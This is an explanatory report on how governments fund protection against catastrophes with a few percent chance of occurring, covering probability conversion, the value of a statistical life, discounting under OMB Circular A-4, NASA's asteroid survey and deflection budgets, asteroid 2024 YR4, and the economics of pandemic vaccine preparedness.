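# How governments budget against catastrophes with a few percent chance of happening

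## Probabilities, the value of a life, and the two ways governments pay

Governments protect their populations against some disasters that are unlikely in any given year, such as asteroid impacts, severe pandemics, great earthquakes and long failures of the electricity grid. The chance of each can still reach a few percent over a decade, the life of a building or a century. Each could kill thousands of people or do damage on the scale of a national economy, and this report calls an event that does so a catastrophe. It calls a chance between 1% and 10% over a stated period a single-digit-percent risk.

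Governments fund protection either through an appropriation, in which a legislature votes the money, or through a mandate, a rule that makes private owners or firms pay. Many governments also have written methods for judging whether protection is worth its cost. Officials developed these methods largely on hazards with long records, such as road crashes, floods and air pollution. Catastrophes from artificial intelligence have no such record, so the only probabilities available for them are elicited, meaning that researchers get them by asking people for their judgement.

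### Why a probability needs a period

A "few percent" chance has no definite meaning without a time period. A 3% chance every year adds up to a 78% chance over 50 years, while a 3% chance per century comes to 1.5% over the same period.

To convert between periods, let *q* be the chance in one year, and suppose that it stays the same from year to year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *T* years without the event is then (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance *p* of at least one event in *T* years is

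*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*, and so *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

A 3% chance over 50 years is equivalent to an annual chance of *q* = 1 − 0.97^(1/50) = 0.00061, or about 0.061%. Dividing 3% by 50 gives 0.06%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut is inaccurate when the total chance is large. For example, adding up a 3% annual chance over 50 years gives 150%, which is impossible.

Engineers often express the same probability as a return period, the average time between events of a given size, which is 1 divided by *q*. The 3%-in-50-years event has a return period of about 1,640 years, and a return period of 2,475 years is about a 2% chance in 50 years. A 1,640-year event can happen two years in a row, so the term misleads people who take it as a schedule.

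The formula also depends on the yearly chance staying constant. Strain builds up on some earthquake faults, so the chance of a rupture rises with time since the last one, and the risk from a new technology changes as the technology does. In such cases *q* is only an average over the period.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the dollar benefit they assign to preventing one expected death. It is based on willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in a risk. Suppose workers in one trade face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job each year, and employers have to pay them $1,420 a year more than similar workers in a safer trade. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk ($1,420 ÷ 0.0001) gives a VSL of $14.2 million. That is the total extra pay of 10,000 such workers,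 among whom the extra risk causes one death a year on average.

Economists do this with large sets of wage data, using statistical methods to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill or bad hours. They also look at purchases, such as how much extra buyers pay for a safer car. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people what they would pay. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect, because workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs and people answering a survey aren't spending real money.

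In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson calls the value of a statistical life (VSL) an often-misunderstood metric and describes it as what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. It does not measure what a family would pay to save one of its members, or what a government should spend to rescue a trapped miner whose name is in the newspapers. Economists dispute whether the VSL still applies to a risk as large as 1%, or to one that falls on a whole population at once.

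The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department updates each year, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method has not changed since 2013, so the 56% rise comes from inflation and growth in real incomes, since richer people pay more for safety. The British counterpart, the "value of a prevented fatality", is a little over £2 million in recent prices, roughly a fifth of the American figure. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method, because the British number is based on surveys and the American one on wages.

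American agencies choose their own VSL figures. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and rules, has never required a particular one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, OMB's 2003 guidance cites academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million without recommending any. The top of that range is about $16 million in 2023 dollars. The guidance also advises against varying the VSL by age.

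In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the adult figure, for use in sensitivity analysis. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), partly because the evidence consisted of four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando. The commission returned to a single value for everyone.

### From a probability to a sum of money

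Expected annual loss is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the deaths or damage it would cause. An event with a 3% chance of happening in 50 years has a yearly probability of about 0.00061. If it would kill 10,000 people, which is toward the lower end of what counts as a catastrophe, the expected loss is about 6.1 deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, that is roughly $86 million a year.

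A programme that removes a fifth of the risk prevents about 1.2 expected deaths a year, so it is worth about $17 million a year. If it costs $10 million a year, its benefit-cost ratio (the money value of the harm prevented divided by the cost) is 1.7, and its implied cost per life (the spending for each expected death prevented) is about $8.2 million. Anyone can calculate the implied cost per life from a budget and a risk estimate, even if no official chose it, and it varies widely among real programmes.

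The period matters as much as the percentage. The table applies "3%" over four different periods to the same 10,000 deaths.

| Risk as stated | Chance per year | Return period | Chance over 50 years | Expected deaths per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every year | 3% | 33 years | 78% | 300 | $4.3 billion |
| 3% in 10 years | 0.30% | 329 years | 14% | 30 | $432 million |
| 3% in 50 years | 0.061% | 1,642 years | 3% | 6.1 | $86 million |
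| 3% in 100 years | 0.030% | 3,284 years | 1.5% | 3.0 | $43 million |

The sum that a government could justify spending differs by a factor of about a hundred between the top row and the bottom one.

### Discounting

Protection usually costs money now and prevents harm later. Analysts compare the two by discounting, which reduces future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate *r*, a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency expected compliance with new emission limits for gas turbines to cost $5.68 million in 2032 (EPA, 2026). Discounted to 2024, that cost is $4.49 million at 3% and $3.31 million at 7%.

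The choice of discount rate changes the answer modestly over eight years but can reverse it over fifty. Suppose the $17 million-a-year programme needs a single payment of $300 million at the start and then delivers its benefit every year for 50 years.

| Discount rate | Value today of the benefits | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $543 million | 1.8 |
| 3% | $445 million | 1.5 |
| 3.5% | $406 million | 1.4 |
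| 7% | $239 million | 0.8 |

The programme's benefits exceed its cost at the first three discount rates but not at 7%, even though the hazard is the same. The choice of rate matters even more for harm a century away. Preventing one death is valued at $14.2 million today, but preventing one a century from now counts as about $2 million at 2% and about $16,000 at 7%. Letting the VSL grow with future incomes offsets part of this reduction.

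All of these rates are or have been official. According to Cordes (2026), *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, OMB began with a default of 10% after inflation and tax, lowered it to 7% in 1992, and accepted 3% as an alternative. OMB used the return on private investment as its benchmark because public projects use up money that would otherwise have earned that return. The UK government derives its 3.5% from a model of economic growth, the Ramsey approach. It starts with 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, then adds the expected growth of consumption, 2% a year, multiplied by 1.0, which measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

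### Circular A-4, rewritten and restored

OMB first issued Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on regulatory analysis, in September 2003. In the memorandum *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, Graham, who then ran OMB's regulatory office, explained that the circular would cover "economically significant" rules, generally those with an effect of $100 million or more a year on the economy.

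The text went unchanged for twenty years. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, date the proposed revision to 6 April 2023 and trace it to an executive order on modernising regulatory review. OMB published the final version on 9 November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) compares the two versions section by section. The default discount rate rose from 1.7% in the draft to 2.0%. OMB told agencies to extend their estimates far enough into the future to include all the benefits and costs, and in some cases to count effects on people outside the United States. It also cut most of the draft's summary of research on the VSL, saying the research was unsettled.

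For rare disasters, the longer horizon and the lower discount rate both tended to count more of the harm prevented. Catastrophic risk itself got less attention. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) has subsections on the economic value of uncertain outcomes, on long-term discounting and on the relationship between discounting and risk, but none with catastrophe in its heading. Commenting on the draft, LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, had asked OMB to include catastrophic and existential risks in the scope of analysis, including those far in the future, and to use a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects.

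Expected annual loss treats 6.1 deaths every year and 10,000 deaths once in 1,640 years as equally bad. An analyst who accepts that is risk-neutral, and in the 2003 circular OMB told agencies to assume risk neutrality in general and to explain any departure from it. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they would pay more to avoid the single large disaster. The standard economic reason is that a dollar matters more to people who have already lost a great deal.

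In 2023 OMB estimated how much more a dollar matters to someone poorer, in order to weigh gains to poor people against gains to rich ones. It used an elasticity of 1.4, which means a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much (2 to the power 1.4) to someone whose income has halved. The same reasoning would justify spending well above the expected loss to guard against a catastrophe that halved a nation's income. It would change little for the 10,000-death event, because the whole loss, $142 billion, is about half a percent of a year's American output.

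The revised circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, but OMB soon rescinded it and brought back the 2003 text. Febrizio and colleagues date the rescission to February 2025, while Cordes dates it to January, when President Trump signed the order for it. In April, OMB director Vought (2025) issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, which revoked the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

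The 2023 text also had critics outside the new administration. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, thought that the 1.7% rate implied false precision. The rate was also based on years when central-bank policy had held interest rates down. Cordes preferred a default near 3% and a range that started at 2% and ended at either 4% or 5%. The hypothetical $300 million programme passes comfortably at 3% and narrowly at 5%, so its result would have been fairly stable under that proposal. Under the restored circular, an agency that reports results at both 3% and 7% would have to publish one benefit-cost ratio well above 1 and another below 1.

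### An agency that stopped counting

Robinson notes that presidents of both parties have kept the benefit-cost requirement since Ronald Reagan introduced it in 1981, and that President Trump extended it to more agencies in 2025. But the requirement does not determine which benefits are given a dollar value. In the January 2026 analysis of the turbine rule, EPA said it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine soot that can lodge deep in the lungs, and preventing deaths from it had accounted for much of the dollar value of American air-pollution rules.

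EPA gave uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its earlier single-figure estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It objected in particular to assigning an average benefit to each ton of pollution removed, regardless of where it was emitted, and it doubted the estimates of harm in places where the air already meets the legal standard. The agency said it would keep counting emissions but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it had enough confidence in its models. The turbine analysis therefore puts industry's net saving at $34 million to $87 million (at the 3% rate) but reports the effects on air quality only in tons, with 15 to 296 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides a year by 2032 and 54 more tons of ammonia.

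The change is narrower than some news reports suggested. It covers two pollutants, although these accounted for most of the money at stake in many air rules. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the money value of saving lives when it sets new clean air rules. The EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied in a post quoted by ABC News (2026), "EPA will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". Other agencies have kept the VSL. The Transportation Department's $14.2 million figure took effect in March 2026, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped only its higher figure for children.

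Robinson objects that leaving an uncertain benefit out of the sum amounts to treating it as zero. Her example is the national soot standard, which EPA had estimated would cost about $590 million in 2032 while providing more than $22 billion in benefits and preventing at least 2,000 deaths. Costs would exceed benefits only if EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of more than about 37. EPA is right that the exact figure is uncertain, but the uncertainty is far smaller than that. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also defends the methods as peer-reviewed and used by the agency for decades.

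The dispute matters for catastrophes because estimates of their risks are far less certain. Epidemiologists have measured deaths from soot in large populations for decades, but nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics. If an agency may drop a benefit because its size is uncertain, its analysis of protection against almost any rare disaster can show a cost in dollars but a benefit of zero.

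### Appropriations and mandates

When a government issues a mandate, someone else pays for it. A power company that has to install a scrubber buys it with its own money and may pass the cost on to its customers. The $590 million that EPA expected the soot standard to cost in 2032 therefore never appears as spending in the agency's accounts, and measuring protection by public budgets alone misses it. An appropriation does appear there once the legislature has voted it. A budget request is not an appropriation, only what the executive asked for, and legislatures often vote more or less. Governments can use either mandates or appropriations to fund preparedness, meaning measures taken before a disaster to reduce the harm. Relief for the victims afterwards comes mostly from appropriations.

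The two routes face different tests. Federal agencies must analyse the major rules they write, a duty that OMB (2023), in its notice issuing the revised circular, bases on Executive Order 12866 of 1993 and the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. An agency that wants to make private firms spend $200 million a year on protection must therefore estimate what the protection is worth and submit the estimate to OMB.

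No such order binds Congress when it votes $200 million for the same purpose. Circular A-94 covers the analysis of federal programmes, but OMB addresses it to the heads of executive departments and agencies, who prepare proposals, and Congress may vote the money even if no one has calculated a benefit-cost ratio. Some kinds of spending are exceptions. The Army Corps of Engineers has to weigh benefits against costs for flood-control projects, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency generally expects the same of applicants for its hazard-reduction grants. The federal requirement for mandates does not apply to the states and cities that adopt most American building codes.

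## Budget accounts: finding and deflecting asteroids

Governments pay for protection against asteroids through appropriations because no firm is responsible for the hazard, so a mandate would apply to no one. Most of the money comes from the United States, through NASA. Asteroid protection is also unusual because an agency compared benefits with costs before Congress set a target.

### How often asteroids hit

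Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones, so small impacts happen much more often. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated the average interval between impacts of each size. The chances per century in the table follow from those intervals.

| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Return period | Chance per century | Possible scale of damage |
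|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 | 2,000 years | 4.9% | A city |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 years | 0.33% | A region |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 years | 0.014% | The whole world |

NASA has since used shorter intervals for the two smaller sizes, about 1,000 and 20,000 years, which would raise the chances of an impact within a century to 9.5% and 0.5%. On either set of figures, only the 50-metre impact has a single-digit-percent chance. Most impacts of that size would not be catastrophes, because they would happen over oceans or thinly populated land. An object of roughly 50 metres exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, flattening about 2,000 square kilometres of forest and killing few people, if any.

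Before astronomers began systematic searches, most of the expected deaths came from the largest objects. A 1-kilometre asteroid could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. If it killed one person in ten, or about 800 million people, that would average about 1,100 deaths a year over 700,000 years. Astronomers have now found more than 96% of the asteroids of that size, and none of them is on course to hit Earth in the next century. The remaining 4% account for about 45 expected deaths a year. The 2010 committee put expected deaths from asteroids of all sizes at 91 a year worldwide, when astronomers had already found most of the large ones.

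Finding asteroids lowers the estimate because astronomers can calculate a known object's orbit decades ahead and show that it will miss Earth. If one were going to hit, a government would probably have years to deflect it. The information from a survey therefore saves lives only in the unlikely case that an asteroid is on course to hit Earth.

### The 2003 benefit-cost study

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. With that search going well, NASA asked a team of scientists and engineers in 2002 whether it should look for smaller ones, and the team reported in August 2003.

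The team estimated how many objects of each size exist, how often they hit, and how many people they would kill through blast, tsunamis or worldwide effects. It then simulated telescopes on the ground and in space to see how quickly each would find the objects and how much of the risk it would remove. It put a money value on the harm prevented and compared this with the cost of building and running the telescopes. It recommended cataloguing 90% of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. This would remove about 90% of the risk from objects under a kilometre and reduce expected casualties from roughly 300 a year to fewer than 30. The systems that could do this within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million, and the team found that each one's benefits greatly exceeded its cost.

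That result hardly depends on the value of a statistical life. Preventing 270 deaths a year for ten years comes to 2,700 expected deaths, so even the $397 million system would cost only about $150,000 per death prevented. American agencies were already using values of several million dollars. The 2003 estimate relied heavily on tsunamis, and later research suggests that asteroids falling in the ocean make less destructive waves than the team assumed. If the true benefit were only a tenth as large, the cost would rise to about $1.5 million per death prevented, still below the values agencies were using.

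The sum leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which would add little because governments would so rarely need to do it. At a hypothetical $5 billion per deflection, and with a 0.33% chance per century of an impact by a 140-metre asteroid, the expected cost is about $17 million per century. The sum also leaves out the chance that the deflection fails, which matters more because a catalogue is worth much less to a government that cannot act on it.

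### A target without a budget

In the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, Congress adopted the team's target and told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more by 2020. The Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that spending on the search was less than $4 million a year in the five years after the act. That was about 0.02% of NASA's budget and less than the agency spent on travel for its headquarters staff. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not start a new programme within its existing budget.

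The National Research Council's 2010 committee judged $4 million a year too little to meet the target and described what three larger budgets would buy. With $10 million a year, NASA could continue the existing searches and radar observations and do some research, but not complete the 140-metre survey. With $50 million, it could also support a large ground-based telescope and finish the survey by about 2030. With $250 million a year for about a decade, it could add a space telescope, a deflection test, or both, and finish the survey as early as 2022. The committee compared the choice to buying insurance and left policymakers to decide how much to buy.

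Spending then rose quickly. The White House proposed a fivefold increase in 2010, when the Obama administration was also planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. Dreier, the Planetary Society's head of space policy, calculated that annual spending grew from $3.3 million to $137.8 million over 15 years, although the basic argument for it had not changed. Disasters and near misses do not explain the timing well either, because the growth began three years before a 20-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. The slides for The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* conclude that "External events drive policy" while "Internal events drive funding". Dreier's evidence comes from one agency's history, so it can show that the rise started before Chelyabinsk but not how much money the agency would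 have received without the explosion.

Part of the new money paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), the first attempt to move an asteroid, which cost about $325 million. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, at roughly 6 kilometres a second. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened the orbit, previously 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. Rock thrown backwards from the crater added to the push, so an asteroid made of different material might move less. The test still showed that a spacecraft can shift an object of about the size Congress told NASA to look for.

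### One telescope and the years after it

The biggest item in NASA's asteroid budget is now the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but give off heat, so an infrared telescope can find objects that visible-light telescopes miss. The figures below come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) and are in millions of dollars by fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The 2024 figure comes from NASA's operating plan, and the later figures are only amounts the executive requested or planned to request.

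| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Other searches and analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, operating plan | 255.7 | 41.0 | 296.7 |
| 2026, request | 266.3 | 38.0 | 304.2 |
| 2027, planned | 305.5 | 40.8 | 346.3 |
| 2028, planned | 37.1 | 44.0 | 81.0 |
| 2029, planned | 33.1 | 51.0 | 84.1 |
| 2030, planned | 33.0 | 41.0 | 74.0 |

The telescope took 86% of the 2024 total, which was about 1.2% of NASA's budget. The planned total drops by more than three-quarters in 2028, when the telescope is due to launch. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 total was somewhat below the National Research Council's $250 million option, and the planned totals from 2028 are close to its $50 million option.

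Whether $296.7 million a year is too much or too little depends largely on whether benefits to people outside the United States are counted. At the current American VSL of $14.2 million, preventing all 91 expected deaths a year in the committee's estimate would be worth about $1.3 billion a year. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so their share of the benefit is about $55 million. In the restored Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to concentrate on effects within the United States, which would favour the lower figure. The circular does not bind Congress, which has paid for a survey that protects people in every country.

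A fall in spending after launch is partly reasonable, because most of a catalogue's cost comes at the start and the orbits remain useful for decades. But the search will continue after launch. By the time of the 2026 request, NASA had found only about 45% of the objects larger than 140 metres, with more than 11,000 known and an estimated 13,000 still missing. NEO Surveyor's planned five-year survey should find at least two-thirds of the missing ones, which on NASA's figures would raise the share to about 82%. Congress's deadline for reaching 90% was 2020, but NASA expects to pass that level only around 2038, within about a decade of launch. NASA's schedule has the mission ending in September 2033, so reaching 90% depends on ground telescopes or on money to keep NEO Surveyor running longer.

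Astronomers have to observe a newly found asteroid repeatedly before they can predict its path, so new telescopes also create work for older ones. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, warned that NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile would probably require substantially more follow-up observations. NASA's plan for all its other searches and analysis, which includes no successor to DART, starts at $38.0 million in 2026, peaks at $51.0 million in 2029 and then falls to $41.0 million.

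Paying for protection one project at a time also leaves each project open to cuts for reasons unrelated to the hazard. In 2022, Congress provided $142 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, but NASA did not let the project spend most of it, according to the Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*. NASA asked for only about $40 million for 2023 and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 to make room for other missions, although the chance of an impact had not changed. The alliance campaigns for space programmes, but the delay is not in dispute.

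NASA has since lowered its estimate of the development cost from $1,228.6 million to $1,192.2 million and kept the launch date of June 2028. Congress voted $300.0 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade, its largest component, was ready.

For 2027 the White House asked for a 46% cut to NASA's science programmes but requested $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that the request would probably end, and observed that the missions close to launch survived. Kiraly (2026), in *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*, reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved exactly $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor in May. This is less than the $305.5 million that NASA had planned, but Congress had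 already provided extra money in 2026, and the total for the two years is slightly more than originally planned.

The Senate committee's draft, released on 12 November, would give NASA more money overall. It would provide $7.43 billion for science, compared with $6 billion in the House bill and $3.9 billion in the request (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Neither bill was law in early December. Kiraly writes in The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub* that a stopgap law holds NASA's funding flat until 11 December and that senators expect another one to follow.

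The same budget funds a smaller project, OSIRIS-APEX, an existing NASA spacecraft that could study the asteroid Apophis. Apophis is larger than the Empire State Building and will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, without hitting it. The White House proposed ending the mission, which costs only about $20 million a year, in both its 2026 and 2027 requests. Congress provided $19.9 million for 2026, and the House committee approved $20.0 million for 2027.

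Europe also funds this work project by project. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Hera in October 2024, at a cost of about €363 million, to measure the crater and the mass of Dimorphos in order to find out how efficiently DART moved it. Hera is part of a space-safety programme that is optional for ESA's member countries, which decide how much to contribute at meetings held about every three years. In November 2025 they agreed to fund another mission, Ramses, which will accompany Apophis during its flyby.

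### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, and early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Over the next two months, astronomers and governments had to deal with a risk of a few percent from a known object on a known date, which is rare for a potential catastrophe.

Two international bodies, both set up after a 2013 United Nations recommendation, deal with such warnings. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space agencies, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the agencies that might deflect an asteroid. They had agreed on three thresholds in advance.

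| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time before impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit | Yes |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years | No |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years | Yes, on the central size estimate |

The estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, and on 29 January IAWN sent its notice, which ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes as the first such threat communication. The asteroid also reached level 3 out of 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with its energy. SMPAG met in Vienna in early February and decided that it was too early to start a deflection project. It agreed to watch the estimates and meet again if they rose.

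NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after and 0.004% by 24 February. This rise and collapse is normal. Early observations leave a wide range of places where the asteroid might be on the date of the close approach. If every place in that range is equally likely, the chance of impact is roughly Earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometres divided by the width of the range. A 1% chance corresponds to a range of about 1.3 million kilometres, and a 3.1% chance to one of about 410,000. As observations narrowed the range, Earth stayed inside it and took up a larger fraction of it, so the chance rose. Once a few more observations put Earth outside the range, the chance dropped almost to zero.

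The asteroid therefore remained likely to miss even as the estimate rose, with odds of about 31 to 1 against an impact at 3.1%. The estimate was nevertheless a fair basis for a decision at the time. If an impact would have killed 10,000 people on average, allowing for the ocean and empty land along the possible path, a 3.1% chance meant 310 expected deaths. Preventing them would have been worth $4.4 billion at the American VSL, more than 13 times what DART cost. Waiting was still the better choice in February, because a few more weeks of observation cost almost nothing and were likely to settle the question. The decision would have been harder if the chance had still been 3% in spring 2025, when the asteroid faded from view until 2028. Waiting for it to return would have left only about four years for a deflection.

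Observatories around the world gave the asteroid priority, but no government started to build a spacecraft in response. Astronomers got about four hours of director's reserve time on the heavily oversubscribed James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid's size. Three months after the alarm peaked, the White House asked for $38.0 million for NASA's other asteroid searches in 2026, down from $41.0 million in 2024. NASA gave "cost efficiencies" as the reason.

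The observations that ruled out an Earth impact left a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. That chance later rose to 4.3%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. The three thresholds apply only to Earth. An impact on the Moon would not have endangered people on the ground, but debris could have damaged satellites. Astronomers therefore requested more of the director's reserved time on Webb. In answers that NASA published, they explained that they would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again.

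The James Webb Space Telescope detected asteroid 2024 YR4 on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Burdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the images to cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position by a factor of more than 30. It predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre in 2032, give or take 800 kilometres. NASA announced on 5 March that it had ruled out a lunar impact.

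## Budget accounts: pandemic stockpiles and vaccine development

Governments pay for protection against pandemics mainly through appropriations, as they do for asteroids, because a company that develops a vaccine for a disease nobody has caught yet has no customers. Pandemics are a far larger risk than asteroids. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate of 7 million to 13 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) from Covid-19, and other estimates are higher.

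### The chance of another Covid

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, including 271 with figures for both duration and deaths. They measured intensity as deaths per thousand people per year. The frequency of epidemics rose and fell over the four centuries, but the proportion of large ones to small ones stayed about the same. Small epidemics are common enough that researchers can estimate the current rate of all epidemics from a couple of decades of data, then use the long-run proportions to estimate the chance of a very large one.

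Marani and colleagues first put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid at about 2% a year, and the chance of living through one in a lifetime at 38%. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a news article from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, instead gives 38% as the chance that someone born in 2000 would have lived through one "by now". The article's version fits better, since 2% a year comes to 35% over 21 years and 80% over 80 years. Marani and colleagues corrected the paper in 2023. Using the corrected method, Glennerster and colleagues put the chance at about 1% a year, or one such pandemic every 105 years.

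Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the risk from influenza alone, using the methods insurers use to set premiums. They counted six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, or roughly one every 50 years. For an outbreak as severe as the 1918 influenza, they used an annual probability of 0.5% to 1.0%, taken from a model built for the insurance industry. Covid killed about 0.09% to 0.16% of the world's population on the estimate above, a larger share than any of those six pandemics but a smaller share than the 1918 influenza.

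Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics for insurers, simulated large numbers of outbreaks and their spread through travel. Its estimate was the highest of these, a 2.5% to 3.3% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as Covid.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, before correction | Covid's scale or worse | 2% | 18% |
| Glennerster and colleagues, after correction | Covid's scale or worse | About 1% | About 9% |
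| Fan and colleagues | Influenza on the scale of 1918 | 0.5% to 1.0% | 5% to 10% |
| Metabiota | Covid's scale or worse | 2.5% to 3.3% | 22% to 29% |

Estimates of the risk of another pandemic like Covid range from a single-digit percentage per decade to a single-digit percentage per year. Those based on the historical record leave out deliberately engineered pandemics, because the record contains none. Even at 1% a year, a pandemic that killed 7 million to 13 million people would cause an average of 70,000 to 130,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with the 91 a year that the National Research Council's committee estimated for asteroids.

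### What early vaccine factories would be worth

Drug companies developed Covid vaccines in record time, but many countries then waited years for enough doses. Glennerster and fellow economists calculated what it would be worth to build vaccine factories before the next pandemic. They combined the chance of a pandemic of each size with the harm it would do, counting deaths, lost economic output and the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. For deaths, they used a worldwide value of a statistical life (VSL) of $1.3 million, less than a tenth of the American figure. They capped pandemic severity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, based on the highest credible death toll for the 1918 pandemic.

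The expected loss was $712 billion a year, ranging from about $350 billion under optimistic assumptions to more than $2.1 trillion under pessimistic ones. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022), a slide presentation of an earlier version of the work, put it at $800 billion. At the study's 4% discount rate, a loss of $712 billion a year has a present value of $17.8 trillion.

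One study estimated the value of building enough capacity in advance to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. The programme would cost about $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. Its net present value, meaning its benefits minus its costs in today's money, would be $735 billion. That is over $500 billion more than under the present policy, in which governments invest as fast as they can once a pandemic has begun.

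At a 4% discount rate, $5 billion a year forever is worth $125 billion today, so the full commitment is about $185 billion. Adding that cost back to the $735 billion net gain gives total benefits of about $920 billion, or five times the cost. A rough recalculation at 7%, the rate in the restored Circular A-4, still gives benefits of about three times the cost. The gain over waiting is only about 3% of the expected loss from pandemics, so the result does not depend on vaccines preventing most of the harm.

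The frequency estimate is one weak point. Glennerster and colleagues assume that epidemics will keep arriving at the rate of the past 20 years, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. They also assume that the long-run proportions hold for pandemics larger than almost any on record. Even if pandemics were half as likely as they estimate, the benefits would be more than twice the cost.

Factories built in advance may not work when needed. In 2012 the US government signed contracts for reserve vaccine capacity, including at a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions. When the plant began making Covid vaccines, workers contaminated one vaccine with ingredients from another, and hundreds of millions of doses were never used. The study accounts for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them, but a reserve factory can also fail because its staff have had little practice.

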